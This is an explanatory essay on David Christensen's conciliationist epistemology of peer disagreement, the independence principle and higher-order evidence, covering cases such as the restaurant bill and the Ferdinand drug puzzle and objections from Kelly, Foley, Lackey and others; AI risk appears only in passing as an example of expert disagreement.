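# David Christensen on peer disagreement, the independence principle, and the dispute over AI existential risk

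## The restaurant bill and Christensen's case for changing your mind

The epistemology of disagreement is the study of how people should respond when they learn that someone else, apparently just as well placed to judge, has reached a different conclusion. The question comes up wherever informed people differ over a matter of fact, such as the effect of a tax cut on the poor or the chance that AI will cause human extinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers as a group began to study it in detail only in the 21st century.

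David Christensen has taught at Brown University since 2007 and works mainly on epistemology, the theory of knowledge and rational belief (Brown University, *David Christensen*). In *Judging One's Own Case* (2026), he argues that evidence about how well people are thinking bears on what they should believe about other things, which is the idea behind most of the work described here.

Christensen usually works with credences, which are degrees of confidence in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.55 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is slightly more likely than not. Credences suit the subject because disagreement can give people reason to be less confident in a claim without giving them reason to stop believing it.

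Some disagreements call for no change of belief. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines a friend who thinks Christensen probably had cereal for breakfast, when Christensen vividly remembers bacon and eggs. The friend lacks his evidence. Another friend is convinced that her child is the best violinist in the school, but parents tend to overrate their children. When the friend plainly knows more, it is just as clear that one should change one's mind. The hard cases involve an epistemic peer, someone whom a person has good reason to think equally well informed and equally likely to judge the question correctly.

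Conciliationism is the view that people who learn that a peer disagrees with them should often move substantially toward the peer's belief. On the steadfast view, people may often keep their confidence, at least if their original reasoning was good. Many positions lie between the two. Christensen, a conciliationist, told Richard Marshall in the interview *Disagreement* that the two sides differ mainly over whether people may dismiss a dissenter using the same reasoning that led them to the disputed opinion.

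### Dinner for five

In Christensen's best-known example, five people finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the cost evenly. Everyone can see the bill's total. One diner works out the shares in his head and becomes highly confident that each person owes $43. His friend does the same and becomes highly confident that each owes $45.

The two have eaten out together for years and have always divided the bill this way. They usually get the same answer, and when they have differed, they have been right equally often. Tonight neither is especially tired or alert, neither has had more wine or coffee than the other, and neither felt more or less sure of the calculation than usual.

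Christensen thinks it is clear that the diner should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45. He also thinks the diner should end up giving the two figures roughly equal credence, though he grants that this is less obvious. That means a credence of at most one half in each, and a little less if both people might have made a mistake. If a few more peers at the table also get $45, the diner should believe that $43 is wrong.

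Christensen notes in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011) that even opponents of conciliationism typically accept the verdict about the restaurant bill. They dispute the explanation, because it determines whether the verdict carries over to politics or philosophy, where nobody can settle a disagreement with a calculator.

### Watches and weather forecasts

The diner might reply, "The answer is $43. My friend got $45, so she made the mistake, and I can ignore her." The philosophers Richard Foley and Thomas Kelly have both defended more careful versions of this reply. Christensen agrees that the friend's answer is some evidence that she made a mistake. But it is also evidence that the diner made one, and nothing so far makes one more likely than the other.

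Christensen compares the situation to two watches that show different times. A man's year-old Acme, which has always kept good time, reads 4:10. His friend's year-old Acme, which has an equally good record, reads 4:20. He now has reason to trust her watch less than before, and just as much reason to trust his own less, regardless of which one he is wearing.

A watch is an instrument, though, and a person's own reasoning is not something they consult from outside. Perhaps thinking a problem through from the inside gives people a reason to favor their own answer. Christensen tests this with two meteorologists who trained together, study the same data and have equally good forecasting records. Their models require judgments of similarity as well as calculation, so the case is closer to real controversies than the restaurant is. One arrives at a credence of 0.55 in rain tomorrow and the other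 at 0.45. His argument that they should move toward each other depends on what they would have said beforehand:

1. Before they start work, each meteorologist should say that if they end up disagreeing, either one is equally likely to have made the error.
2. Each knows in advance that, if this happens, their own reasoning will seem convincing to them.
3. When the disagreement arrives, the fact that their own reasoning seems convincing therefore tells them nothing new about who made the error.
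4. Unless they learn something else (one of them was yawning all morning, say), each should still think the two of them equally likely to have made it.
5. Someone who thinks this should move toward the other's forecast.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. A defender of the steadfast view can reply that the meteorologist who reasoned well has a good argument as well as a feeling of conviction. Kelly's objections develop this reply. Christensen answers briefly with a larger dinner party, where 17 expert mental calculators all get $45 and an ordinarily competent diner remains just as confident in $43. He says the diner is being grossly irrational, even if $43 happens to be correct. The example is persuasive against anyone who thinks that being right is always enough, but less decisive against someone who thinks that good reasoning counts for something and that 17 experts can outweigh it.

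Christensen draws two principles from these cases, and he describes both as rough. First, people should assess the possible explanations of a disagreement independently of their own reasoning on the disputed matter. Second, they should move toward the other person's belief to the extent that this assessment makes their own error as good an explanation as the other person's error. The first principle is an early form of what Christensen later called the independence principle.

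The principles also explain why people may sometimes keep their beliefs when others disagree. If a friend is confident that she is the messiah, general facts about mental illness give others a reason to doubt her judgment, and that reason doesn't depend on arguments about whether she is the messiah. The same is true of the violinist's parent. The diner has no comparable reason to doubt his friend's judgment.

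### An answer of $450

A variation on the dinner seems to be a counterexample to the rule. The friend announces that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. The diner can surely remain confident that this is wrong. But his natural reason, that one share can't exceed the total, is the reasoning behind his own view.

Christensen uses another example to argue that the diner's initial certainty is not what protects him. A lottery has a million tickets. Each ticket carries three six-digit numbers, and their sum is the number that enters the draw. A man adds up the numbers on his friend's ticket, checks the winning number in the newspaper and finds no match. He was already almost certain that the ticket had lost, with a credence of about 0.999999. Then his friend adds up the same numbers and says she has won. Unless she is joking, his confidence should collapse.

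A rough calculation supports Christensen here. If the ticket lost, she must have made an adding mistake that happened to produce the winning number, a roughly one-in-a-million coincidence. If the ticket won, it was the one winner in a million, and he must have made an adding mistake. If they make mistakes equally often, these two possibilities are about equally likely. So a peer's word can be reason to abandon even an extremely high and perfectly rational credence, and something other than high credence must explain the case of the $450 answer.

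Christensen explains the difference between the two cases by the kind of reasoning each person used. In the lottery case, both relied on mental addition, and the man has no reason to think that his was better. In the restaurant, the diner has also checked the figure against the total. Such a check goes wrong much less often than mental arithmetic, and if he had got $450 himself, he would have rejected it for the same reason. He has no reason to believe that his friend made the check and good reason to believe that she did not. He can therefore discount her answer because of what he knows about how each of them reasoned. In Christensen's words, he relies on "considerations about my reasoning, but not on that reasoning itself."

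Christensen's theory depends heavily on this distinction, which can look like a trick. The diner may just be relying on how obvious it is that nobody owes more than the whole bill. Christensen admits that it is hard to find a case with an equally compelling reason on one side and an equally reliable thinker on the other. The best example he can offer is a pair of friends who can tell at a glance, with great but imperfect accuracy, whether an eight-digit number is prime. When they disagree about a number, each should become less confident, even though each still finds their own answer obvious.

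Confidence does matter indirectly. People who are very confident have usually used a reliable method, and two people who apply a reliable method to the same evidence seldom reach different answers. So when a near stranger disagrees with something a person is very sure of, the stranger has probably used a less reliable method. The person loses this reason for favoring their own answer if they learn that the stranger used the same method.

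### Why not live and let live?

A more relaxed way to keep one's opinion is to say that the evidence may allow more than one reasonable conclusion, so that two people can disagree without either having made a mistake. Christensen calls this the "live-and-let-live" attitude, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Adam Elga, and argues that it is less tolerant than it sounds.

Two doctors in the same practice examine a gravely ill patient and study the same records. Only two theories could explain the symptoms. Theory A is somewhat simpler, and theory B fits the data a little better. One doctor gives A a credence of 0.65 and B 0.35, while his colleague gives A 0.35 and B 0.65. They discuss the case and find that he puts more weight on simplicity and she puts more on fit.

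Suppose that the treatment for A is excruciatingly painful. If the first doctor keeps his diagnosis but regards his colleague's as equally rational, he has to tell her that the evidence supports her opinion just as well as his, and then prescribe the painful treatment anyway because his opinion is the one he happened to reach. Christensen argues that if her way of weighing the evidence generally leads to beliefs as accurate as the first doctor's, he has no reason to expect his own to be more accurate this time. If it does not, he should stop calling it equally rational.

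In 2007 Christensen therefore assumed, for most of the argument, that any body of evidence permits only one fully rational response. Philosophers call this assumption uniqueness and its denial permissivism. Many of them find uniqueness hard to believe, so relying on it made his argument harder to accept. But he also argued at the time that a wide enough gap between two opinions would create some pressure to revise them even without uniqueness.

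Christensen has since dropped it. "This is something I've completely changed my mind on," he told Marshall. He now thinks that a peer's disagreement matters because it casts doubt on a person's reliability, meaning their tendency to get the right answer, whether or not it casts doubt on their rationality. Suppose an all-knowing oracle tells two disagreeing meteorologists that both of their forecasts were perfectly rational, but won't say whether it is going to rain. If the second meteorologist's record in past disagreements is as good as the first's, or much better, the first should still become less confident, because her forecast may well be wrong even though it was rational.

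In *Conciliation, Uniqueness and Rational Toxicity*, Christensen distinguishes two kinds of peer. A rationality-peer is as likely as you are to respond rationally to the evidence, and an accuracy-peer is as likely as you are to form an accurate belief. He concedes that he conflated the two in his 2007 paper, where he wrote in general about correct responses to evidence but appealed to track records in his examples. If peers are understood as accuracy-peers, rejecting uniqueness is not enough to avoid conciliationism.

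Some forms of permissivism would still rule out conciliationism. According to pure subjective Bayesianism, people are rational whatever credences they start with, as long as their credences obey the laws of probability and they update them by a fixed rule. Someone with strange enough starting credences could then rationally ignore every peer. Christensen replies that, on a theory this loose, people could also rationally believe on present evidence that Elvis is alive. A more sensible permissivism would exclude the wildest starting points, and it could require everyone to take accuracy-peers seriously while still leaving room for rational disagreement. Conciliationism is therefore compatible with some forms of permissivism, though this doesn't settle which form, if any, is true.

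### How far to move

The 2007 paper contains no formula, but Christensen says that when the two explanations are equally good, people should come close to "splitting the difference" between their credences. He supports this with another version of the doctors' case, in which the colleague is known to be slightly more reliable. The first doctor should then treat the patient for B, even though he directly feels the force of only his own reasoning for A. Anyone who doubts this should ask what the patient would want. Since the doctor should move more than halfway toward a slightly better judge, it would be odd if he did not have to move about halfway toward an equal.

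As a general rule, however, splitting the difference gives the wrong answer when peers agree. In the 2011 paper, Christensen describes someone who is inclined to be almost certain of a claim, remembers that he sometimes makes mistakes, and settles on a credence of 0.92. He then learns that a peer has reached 0.91 on the same issue, presumably after a similar allowance for error. Averaging would take him down to 0.915, but the peer has confirmed his conclusion, so he should go above 0.92. Christensen had already made the point in *Disagreement as Evidence* (2009), with two doctors who reach credences of 0.97 and 0.96 in the same drug dosage.

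Both verdicts can come from one rule in a simplified model. Suppose the claim started at even odds and the two people's judgments are independent of each other. Credences of 0.92 and 0.91 correspond to odds of about 11.5 to 1 and 10 to 1. Multiplying them gives odds of about 116 to 1, or a credence of roughly 0.99. For the two meteorologists, at 0.55 and 0.45, the same rule gives 0.5, halfway between them, because the odds cancel out. Two people who share their evidence may also share their mistakes, so the real boost from agreement should be smaller than this.

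So the equal weight view, which requires giving a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own, does not always require averaging. Christensen points out that Elga, whose work gave the view its name, never said that it did. A full rule would also have to cover people who are not quite peers. The principle extends to them easily. For example, a pollster whose rival surveyed a slightly smaller sample should still move a good way toward the rival's result. Calculating exactly how far to move is harder, especially when many people are involved and some have copied their opinions from others. Philosophers are still working on this. Mulligan (2026), in *The Rational Response to Excessive Confidence*, argues that existing conciliatory rules go wrong when the other party is certain or nearly certain, and proposes a Bayesian rule instead.

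### The price in contested fields

Long before Christensen wrote, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen had worried that equally capable people rejected his philosophical and political views. He did not want to give those views up, and was inclined to conclude that he must have some insight he could not communicate to them. Christensen replies that without some evidence of this insight apart from the disagreement, van Inwagen is in the same position as the meteorologist.

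Christensen accepts most of the consequence that worried van Inwagen. He thinks the parties to a philosophical dispute are fairly often peers, and that many of them should be much less confident than they are. He applies this to his own paper. If half of the peers who read it carefully remained unconvinced, and he had no independent reason to think the mistake was theirs, he ought to become less sure of its conclusions. He expects something similar in morality, religion, politics and economics. Large parts of mathematics, science and everyday knowledge are safe from this loss of confidence, because peers seldom disagree about them. Disagreement is widespread where evidence is thin or unevenly shared, or where people respond to it badly, and Christensen thinks low confidence is the right attitude under those conditions.

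The concession has limits, because people often have impartial reasons to trust themselves over a particular opponent. They may know that they have studied a question carefully, but not whether the other person has. Real controversies also lack the long, clean track records that make the restaurant case clear. In *Disagreement as Evidence*, Christensen admits that it is not obvious what makes someone likely to be right about questions such as abortion or the existence of gods. Anyone applying his view to such a dispute has to decide who the peers are before deciding how much to revise their own belief.

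Christensen also concedes that inquiry might suffer if researchers followed his advice. A field of overconfident researchers may well discover more than a field of suitably modest ones, because its members may pursue a wider range of answers and work harder on ideas they firmly believe in. But he thinks the overconfident researchers would still be irrational. He told Marshall that a philosopher who believed himself to be God's gift to philosophy might write more and better papers as a result, but that this wouldn't make the belief rational.

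## The case for standing firm

Defenders of the steadfast view deny, for several reasons, that the verdict about the restaurant bill applies to disagreement in general. Some argue that people can only start from their own beliefs, and others say that the quality of the arguments matters more than who accepts them.

### Starting from your own beliefs

Richard Foley's *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001) begins with the trust everyone must place in their own mind. Other people's minds work in much the same way, so their opinions deserve some trust too. This trust lapses if someone has a history of errors, lacks important evidence or has had poor training. In a passage Christensen quotes, Foley adds that it also lapses when someone's opinion conflicts with one's own, because "by my lights, the person has become unreliable."

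Foley makes this claim about people whose abilities and evidence are unknown. He thinks someone with specific reason to regard a dissenter as an equal should suspend belief, so he and Christensen differ mainly over strangers. Christensen replies that people should expect a stranger's opinion to be useful evidence unless they know much more than average about the subject.

David Enoch has developed a similar idea, which Justin (2025) discusses in *More Hope for Conciliationism*. Suppose two copy editors with equally good records check the same article, and one finds 76 mistakes and the other 70. In Enoch's view, the first editor is comparing what she takes to be a fact, that there are 76 mistakes, with someone else's opinion, rather than comparing two opinions. She should become less sure of her count and of both editors' reliability, but she may lower her estimate of her colleague's reliability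 more than her estimate of her own.

Adam Elga's main objection to favoring oneself in this way is that it lets people conclude, without evidence, that they are better judges than their peers. If the editor is entitled to be 70% confident that she is right each time the two disagree, then after 100 disagreements she can infer that she was right in about 70 of them. She would then be almost certain that she is the better editor, without having checked any answers. Enoch accepts this consequence because he thinks the alternative leads to skepticism about all our abilities.

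Justin also accuses Enoch of counting the disagreement twice, once against the editor's belief and once against her colleague. This is less convincing, because when Christensen's two watches disagree, their owners should trust both watches less and also be less sure of the time. The problem with Enoch's view is that it lets the editor downgrade her colleague more than herself when her only reason is the disputed count.

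### Newcomb's problem in two worlds

Thomas Kelly argued in *The epistemic significance of disagreement* (2005) that two people may start out equal in evidence and ability, but if one of them then misjudges the evidence, they are no longer in the same position. Only the one who misjudged it needs to change their mind. On his view, disagreement threatens a belief only if the dissenters have good reasons that the believer has failed to appreciate. Brian Weatherson notes in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that Elga calls this the "right reasons" view.

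Kelly illustrates it with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. A player may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box that holds $1,000. A highly accurate predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the player to take only that one, and left it empty otherwise. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether to take one box or two.

Kelly imagines two worlds with exactly the same arguments about the puzzle. In one, opinion is evenly divided, while in the other, everyone happens to find the arguments for taking one box convincing. He thinks a student in the divided world has no more reason to doubt one-boxing than a student in the unanimous world. The second student can imagine intelligent people who would take both boxes. If their position would be reasonable, she already has reason to doubt her own, whether or not such people exist.

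Christensen's case of the 17 expert calculators is a counterexample to the right reasons view. If the diner's $43 is correct, the experts have no good reason for $45 that he has overlooked, but he would still be irrational to remain just as confident. Christensen adds a case in which nobody disagrees. A doctor who has just worked out a patient's dosage learns that she earlier took a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such tasks. She ought to have someone check the dosage even if she is one of the 1% who are unaffected, because she can't tell whether she is and so can't rationally be confident in her answer.

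Christensen replies about the two worlds that possible disagreement shows only that people are fallible, which they already knew, while actual disagreement is evidence that someone has made a mistake this time. Following an argument by Brandon Carey, Justin gives some figures for the copy editors. On 80% of texts they agree and are right, on 10% they agree and are wrong, and on the remaining 10% they disagree, with each of them right half the time. An editor who hasn't yet heard her colleague's count should therefore be 85% confident in her own, and that figure already includes the possibility that they disagree. If her colleague agrees, her confidence should rise to about 89%. If her colleague disagrees, it should fall to 50%.

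People also cannot get the same evidence by imagining what a reasonable peer would think. Christensen points out that someone who has misjudged the evidence will very probably make the same mistake when working out how a rational peer would judge it.

Christensen concedes part of Kelly's point. Suppose one meteorologist reads the data correctly, her colleague misreads them, and neither changes their forecast after learning that they disagree. Both make the mistake of ignoring evidence that they might be wrong, but the colleague has also misread the data. Christensen also grants that a perfectly rational being who was certain of its own perfection could ignore everyone else, though people are not in that position.

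These replies seem to defeat the claim that people who reason well may ignore their peers entirely. But they leave open whether good reasoning should count for something when peers disagree, a possibility Kelly takes up in later work.

### Right and Wrong

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly defends the Total Evidence View, that people should believe what all their evidence supports. This includes first-order evidence, which bears directly on the disputed claim, and higher-order evidence, such as a peer's dissent, which bears on the claim indirectly, by indicating how reliable someone's thinking about it is.

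Christensen adapts two of Kelly's examples. In one, two peers called Right and Wrong study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. Right arrives at 0.2 and Wrong at 0.8. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that they should move equally far when only one of them judged the evidence correctly. He complains that the first-order evidence is "completely swamped by purely psychological facts" about what the two people believe. Their opinions balance each other, but the first-order evidence still counts against the claim, so the total evidence should support a credence somewhat below 0.5.

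In the other example, the evidence again supports 0.2, but Wrong arrives at 0.7 and Wronger at 0.9. They split the difference at 0.8. If conciliationism implies that 0.8 is a rational credence, two people can become rational just by averaging their mistakes. The same problem arises if they multiply odds instead, the method that explained why agreement between peers should raise their confidence. That would take them to about 0.95, even further from what the evidence supports.

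Christensen agrees that 0.8 is not rational here. Conciliationism describes the right response to one piece of evidence, the peer's opinion, and responding correctly to it doesn't correct earlier mistakes. Wrong and Wronger still have good reason to reassess the first-order evidence. The same is true of Wrong in the other example, so he and Right are not equally rational when they both reach 0.5.

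Kelly raised a puzzle about this in conversation with Christensen. Right and Wrong now seem to have the same evidence: the original material, the fact that Right reached 0.2, and the fact that Wrong reached 0.8. If they have the same evidence and the same credence, how can one be more rational than the other?

Christensen answers that the same fact can matter differently to different people. Suppose he takes part in a trial of a drug that makes people bad at algebra without their noticing, and there is a 50% chance that he took the drug. He should be much less confident than usual in his answer to an algebra problem. Anyone else working on the problem can ignore the chance that he took it.

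Opinions work similarly. If someone adds up a bill and gets $43, the thought "I got $43" is no extra evidence for that answer, though a friend's answer of $43 would be. So Right begins at 0.2 because of the first-order evidence, and the only check on her judgment is Wrong's dissent, which takes her to 0.5. For Wrong, both the first-order evidence and Right's opinion support 0.2, so 0.5 is too high. An onlooker who also judges that the evidence supports 0.2 would find that one peer agrees with her and one disagrees. Christensen accepts that the onlooker should stay below 0.5, as Kelly's argument implies.

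Multiplying odds gives the same pattern. A credence of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Multiplied together, these give even odds, so Right ends up at 0.5. The onlooker also multiplies in her own odds of 1 to 4, so she stays at 0.2.

Christensen also challenges the idea that neutral evidence can only dilute other evidence. A museum visitor sees a painting that looks red, then reads a sign explaining that half the canvases in the show are red and the other half are white canvases under deceptive lighting. The sign favors neither color, but after reading it the visitor should no longer think the painting is more likely red than white.

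Christensen's replies show that conciliationists can take first-order evidence seriously. Stewart Cohen's *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* also argues that a qualified equal weight view is compatible with following one's total evidence, according to Olson's 2015 review of *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, a collection Christensen edited with Jennifer Lackey.

But the replies do not show that Kelly is mistaken about Right. Christensen acknowledges that Right has to move all the way to 0.5 only if she is not allowed to use her own correct reasoning as grounds for thinking that Wrong made the mistake. The independence principle forbids her to use it that way, and Kelly rejects that principle.

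Kelly's view also has a practical disadvantage. It lets Right move less than Wrong, but neither can tell which one they are, and Wrong would also think himself entitled to move less. A defender of Kelly can reasonably answer that a theory of rational belief doesn't have to provide usable instructions, but this means the theory gives little help to someone in the middle of a dispute.

### A carefully checked bill

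Lackey and Ernest Sosa object to the independence principle using cases in which someone is justifiably extremely confident. In Christensen's version, a diner works out each person's share of the bill with pencil and paper, checks the result, and then repeats the sum in several ways on a reliable calculator. He gets $43 every time. His friend, who has also been writing figures and pressing buttons, says that she got $45 and was just as careful.

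Many people feel that the diner should remain confident and suspect that something strange has happened to his friend. But he seems to have no reason for this suspicion apart from his own calculation. Sosa writes of a similar case, "Only based on our disagreement can I now demote him." If demoting him on that basis is legitimate, the independence principle is false.

Christensen shares the feeling but explains it differently. Two people who check a simple sum this carefully almost never sincerely report different answers. When their answers do differ, it's likely that one of them is joking, lying, conducting a psychology experiment, suffering from a delusion or only pretending to check. The diner knows that he isn't joking and that he was paying attention, but he can't be nearly as sure about his friend. Christensen borrows Lackey's term "personal information" for this kind of knowledge.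 It gives the diner a reason to favor his own answer, and that reason doesn't depend on the $43 figure. He could have stated it before he saw the bill.

The diner has the same personal information when he does the sum in his head, but it hardly matters in that case. To see why, suppose that something odd leads the friend to announce a wrong answer 100 times in a million, and that the diner can rule out enough of these possibilities for himself to leave only 10 in a million.

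| | Chance of an ordinary slip, for each person | Chance that the friend is the one who is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | 10,000 in a million | about 50% |
| Repeated checking | 1 in a million | about 90% |

Ordinary slips are so common in mental arithmetic that the odd explanations for a disagreement barely affect the result. But once careful checking has almost eliminated slips, the odd explanations are nearly all that remain.

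Christensen uses a similar asymmetry to answer another of Kelly's examples, in which a stranger at a meteorology seminar disagrees with a student about one unrelated claim after another. It would be strange if the student had to give up all his beliefs about these claims. Christensen compares the two people to almanacs. Suppose that 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time and 1% are almost always wrong, and that a reader is sure hers is one of the good ones. If a stranger's almanac contradicts hers once, she should become much less confident in hers on that point. If it contradicts hers 17 times in a row, the stranger almost certainly has one of the bad ones, and she can go back to trusting her own even on the first point. In the same way, the student can keep most of his opinions if he has independent reason to be surer of his own basic competence than of the stranger's.

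Personal information is much less useful in ordinary controversies. Few people have a method for answering political or philosophical questions that is nearly as reliable as a calculator, so an ordinary mistake is usually the best explanation of a disagreement. Personal information also helps less when the groups are large. Christensen told Marshall that in such disputes, the difference between what people know about their own side and what they know about the other becomes "vanishingly small." A person may know that they are sober and sincere, but they can't be much more confident that thousands of allies are than that thousands of opponents are.

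### Disagreement about disagreement

Many able philosophers reject conciliationism, which suggests that conciliationists should doubt their own theory. Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, sets out the argument like this:

1. Peers who recognize that they disagree about a claim should suspend belief in it.
2. Peers recognize that they disagree about conciliationism.
3. They should therefore suspend belief in conciliationism.

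Kelly's early view doesn't have this problem. In his 2005 paper, Kelly admits that he finds it somewhat unsettling when people reject his thesis, but he thinks it wouldn't unsettle him if he were more rational.

Elga exempts conciliationism from its own rule, on the grounds that any fundamental method has to take its own correctness for granted. According to Dixon, Christensen rejects this as question-begging. He instead accepts that conciliationism can give people reason to doubt it, but denies that this makes it false. In the interview with Marshall, he defends this using a principle he calls Minimal Humility. Suppose someone comes to believe a claim after thinking about it casually for a few minutes while high. They then learn that 100 smarter, better informed and sober people have thought about it long and hard, and all independently rejected it. According to Minimal Humility, it would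 not be rational to keep believing the claim.

Hardly anyone would dispute this. But someone could come to believe Minimal Humility while high and then learn that 100 such people reject it. The principle would then require that person to stop believing it, but that doesn't show that the principle is false.

The example shows that a true principle can require people to doubt it. Christensen admits that the example doesn't remove the reason for doubt. He says he is much less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it, and he suspects he is still "a bit more confident" than the theory allows.

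Dixon thinks the difficulty is permanent because philosophers rarely reach consensus. Any defense of conciliationism will rely on premises that some peers reject, so conciliationists will have to suspend belief in the defense as well. Will Fleisher proposes that people can "endorse" a theory, meaning develop and defend it, without believing it. Dixon replies that peers also disagree about whether endorsement is the right attitude.

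Dixon grants that none of this shows conciliationism to be false. To conclude that people should disbelieve it, he adds the principle that if people have good reason to think they will never be justified in believing a theory, they should disbelieve it. This principle looks doubtful. Nobody will ever be justified in believing that the number of grains of sand on Earth is even, but that is no reason to think it is odd. Without the principle, Dixon's argument supports suspending belief in conciliationism, which is close to what Christensen already accepts.

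Justin argues that even suspension may be unnecessary. Dixon's argument treats belief as all or nothing, but a conciliationist who works with credences can account for how many peers disagree and by how much. If eight peers give conciliationism a credence of 0.9 and two give it 0.1, the average is 0.74, which may be high enough for belief. Dixon anticipates this reply and says such cases are unlikely given how much disagreement there actually is. Justin has shown that conciliationists could rationally remain fairly confident in their theory, but not that they can do so given the current level of disagreement.

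A conciliationist who is only moderately confident in the theory still has to decide how to respond to other disagreements. Weatherson argues that the equal weight view gives incoherent advice in a wide range of cases once someone's credence in it falls below 1. A natural response is to hedge by weighting each theory's recommendation by its probability. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 in conciliationism, which recommends a credence of 0.5 in some disputed claim, and 0.4 in the steadfast view, which recommends staying at 0.9. The weighted average is 0.66. Neither theory recommends that figure, which illustrates Weatherson's worry. But the person has still moved more than halfway from 0.9 to 0.5, despite being far from certain that conciliationism is true.

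## What the independence principle asks you to set aside

Christensen's case for the independence principle, which Kelly rejects, starts with people who have reason to distrust their own thinking even though nobody has disagreed with them.

### The Ferdinand puzzle

In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) imagines volunteering for an experiment on a drug that impairs logical reasoning. About 80% of people are susceptible. They feel quite normal but almost always get simple logic puzzles wrong, and videos of earlier trials show them confidently insisting on absurd answers. While he drinks a coffee, the researchers ask him, as practice, what must be true of Ferdinand if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. He is extremely confident that Ferdinand is not a bull. Then the researchers tell him that the drug was in the coffee.

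Christensen thinks his confidence should drop sharply, even if he is one of the 20% who are immune and his reasoning was perfect. He can't show that he is immune by arguing that Ferdinand isn't a bull and that this is the answer he gave, because the people in the videos could have argued the same way. He has to bracket his reasoning, which means setting it aside while he judges how far to trust it.

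You can weigh ordinary counterevidence with the rest of your evidence, without setting any of it aside. Suppose a juror has overwhelming evidence, including video footage, that a man called Jocko committed a murder. If she learns that Jocko has an identical twin, her evidence as a whole no longer shows that he did it, but she can still use all of it to reach her new conclusion. Suppose she learns instead that someone slipped her a drug that distorts judgments about explanations. The evidence against Jocko is as strong as before, and another juror could rely on it, but she can't, because she no longer has reason to trust her own assessment of it.

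Someone who brackets their reasoning about the Ferdinand puzzle may become unsure of the answer, even though the facts of the puzzle guarantee it. They then fail to believe what their evidence entails. Christensen accepts this, because he thinks that responding rationally to higher-order evidence can force people to violate another ideal of rationality, much as keeping a promise can conflict with relieving suffering.

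Maria Lasonen-Aarnio thinks conflicts like this are a reason to think that higher-order evidence should change only people's beliefs about their own reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Higher-Order Evidence*, she argues that if evidence of impairment can override any rule of reasoning, it can also override the rule for handling such evidence. The hierarchy of rules then either goes on forever or stops at a rule that nothing can override. But if one rule can have that status, the ordinary rules of logic might have it too. On her view, a pilot who has correctly worked out that she has enough fuel should stay confident after learning that lack of oxygen may have impaired her, while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support her conclusion. Sophie Horowitz objects that such a pilot could count each of her many judgments as a success and conclude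 that she had never been impaired, which looks worse than a conflict between ideals.

Bracketing also fits badly with standard Bayesian theory, as *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* explains. Before takeoff, the pilot can estimate how likely she is to have enough fuel given certain gauge readings. This estimate doesn't depend on whether she will be short of oxygen when she reads the gauges, because the state of her brain doesn't affect the fuel. In the standard theory, she should therefore keep to the estimate once she is in the air, whatever she learns about her brain. Christensen noticed this mismatch in 2010 and hoped that a better theory of updating might remove it.

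Kelly's Total Evidence View has a simpler explanation for why people should lose confidence in such cases, which is that evidence of error changes their total evidence. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, tests this with two students solving 2.5 × (9 − 3). One is taking a multiple-choice test with five options in random order, so before reading the problem she gives option C a 20% chance of being right. She then calculates 15, which is option C, and becomes extremely confident in that answer. The other student writes down 15 and then learns that she has taken a drug that leaves people right only 20% of the time on such problems. Her confidence should fall to about 20%.

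Both students have a calculation that proves the answer and a statistic that points to 20%, but which one overrides the other depends on the student. A rule to set a calculation aside when its reliability is in doubt explains this difference, while telling both students to consider all their evidence does not.

Most defenders of the steadfast view also need people to set aside some of their own reasoning. Christensen points out that if the diner gives his arithmetic its full weight, it rules out $45 as the correct answer. Anyone who thinks he should become even slightly less confident must therefore accept that he should partly set the arithmetic aside. So the dispute is about how much people should set aside.

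### What counts as "the reasoning"

As Christensen stated it in 2011, the independence principle applies when someone else has expressed a belief about a claim and you are deciding whether, or how, to change your own. The principle requires you to evaluate the other person's credentials without relying on "the reasoning behind" your initial belief. Those credentials include intelligence, care, knowledge of the evidence and freedom from bias.

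It is hard to say exactly what this reasoning includes. If people had to set aside only their conclusion, the diner could argue that each share comes to $42.87 before rounding, so his friend's $45 must be wrong. That begs the question as badly as starting from $43. But setting aside everything that supports their conclusion, even indirectly, might leave people with nothing to judge the other person by.

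Christensen suggested in 2011 that people should set aside only the disputed part of their reasoning. If the friend agrees that each share is $42.87 before rounding but still insists on $45, the diner may use the figure they agree on. This advice doesn't help much when people don't know where their reasoning diverges, which is common in complicated disputes.

Telling people to set aside their evidence doesn't work either. Suppose the diner knows that his friend is bad at sums with 7s in them, and tonight's total has three 7s. The total is part of the evidence for his own answer, but it also gives him a good reason to discount hers.

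### Alicia and the birthdays

Christensen's *Formulating Independence* illustrates the problem with a woman called Alicia. A reliable source tells her that exactly one of Karla and Kayla was born in May, and that either Kayla was born in May or the twins, Layla and Lola, were. She works out that Karla wasn't born in May unless Layla was, and gives this a credence of 0.99. The conclusion follows because if Karla was born in May, Kayla wasn't, so the twins must have been.

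Alicia then learns that someone slipped her a drug that disrupts this kind of reasoning. People on the drug who become highly confident of such a conclusion are wrong 30% of the time. She has taken it before, and her own error rate was the same. She lowers her credence to about 0.7.

Christensen calls this 0.7 Alicia's independent hypothetical credence. To find it, she ignores what the two facts imply about Karla and treats herself as a measuring instrument. She asks how likely a conclusion is to be true, given that someone in her condition became highly confident of it by this kind of reasoning. Because the two facts entail the conclusion, an ordinary probability conditional on them would be 1, so her independent hypothetical credence isn't an ordinary conditional probability.

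An independent hypothetical credence can also be higher than the original one. A hiker whose credence in rain is 0.5 should raise it if she learns that she is usually too optimistic about the weather.

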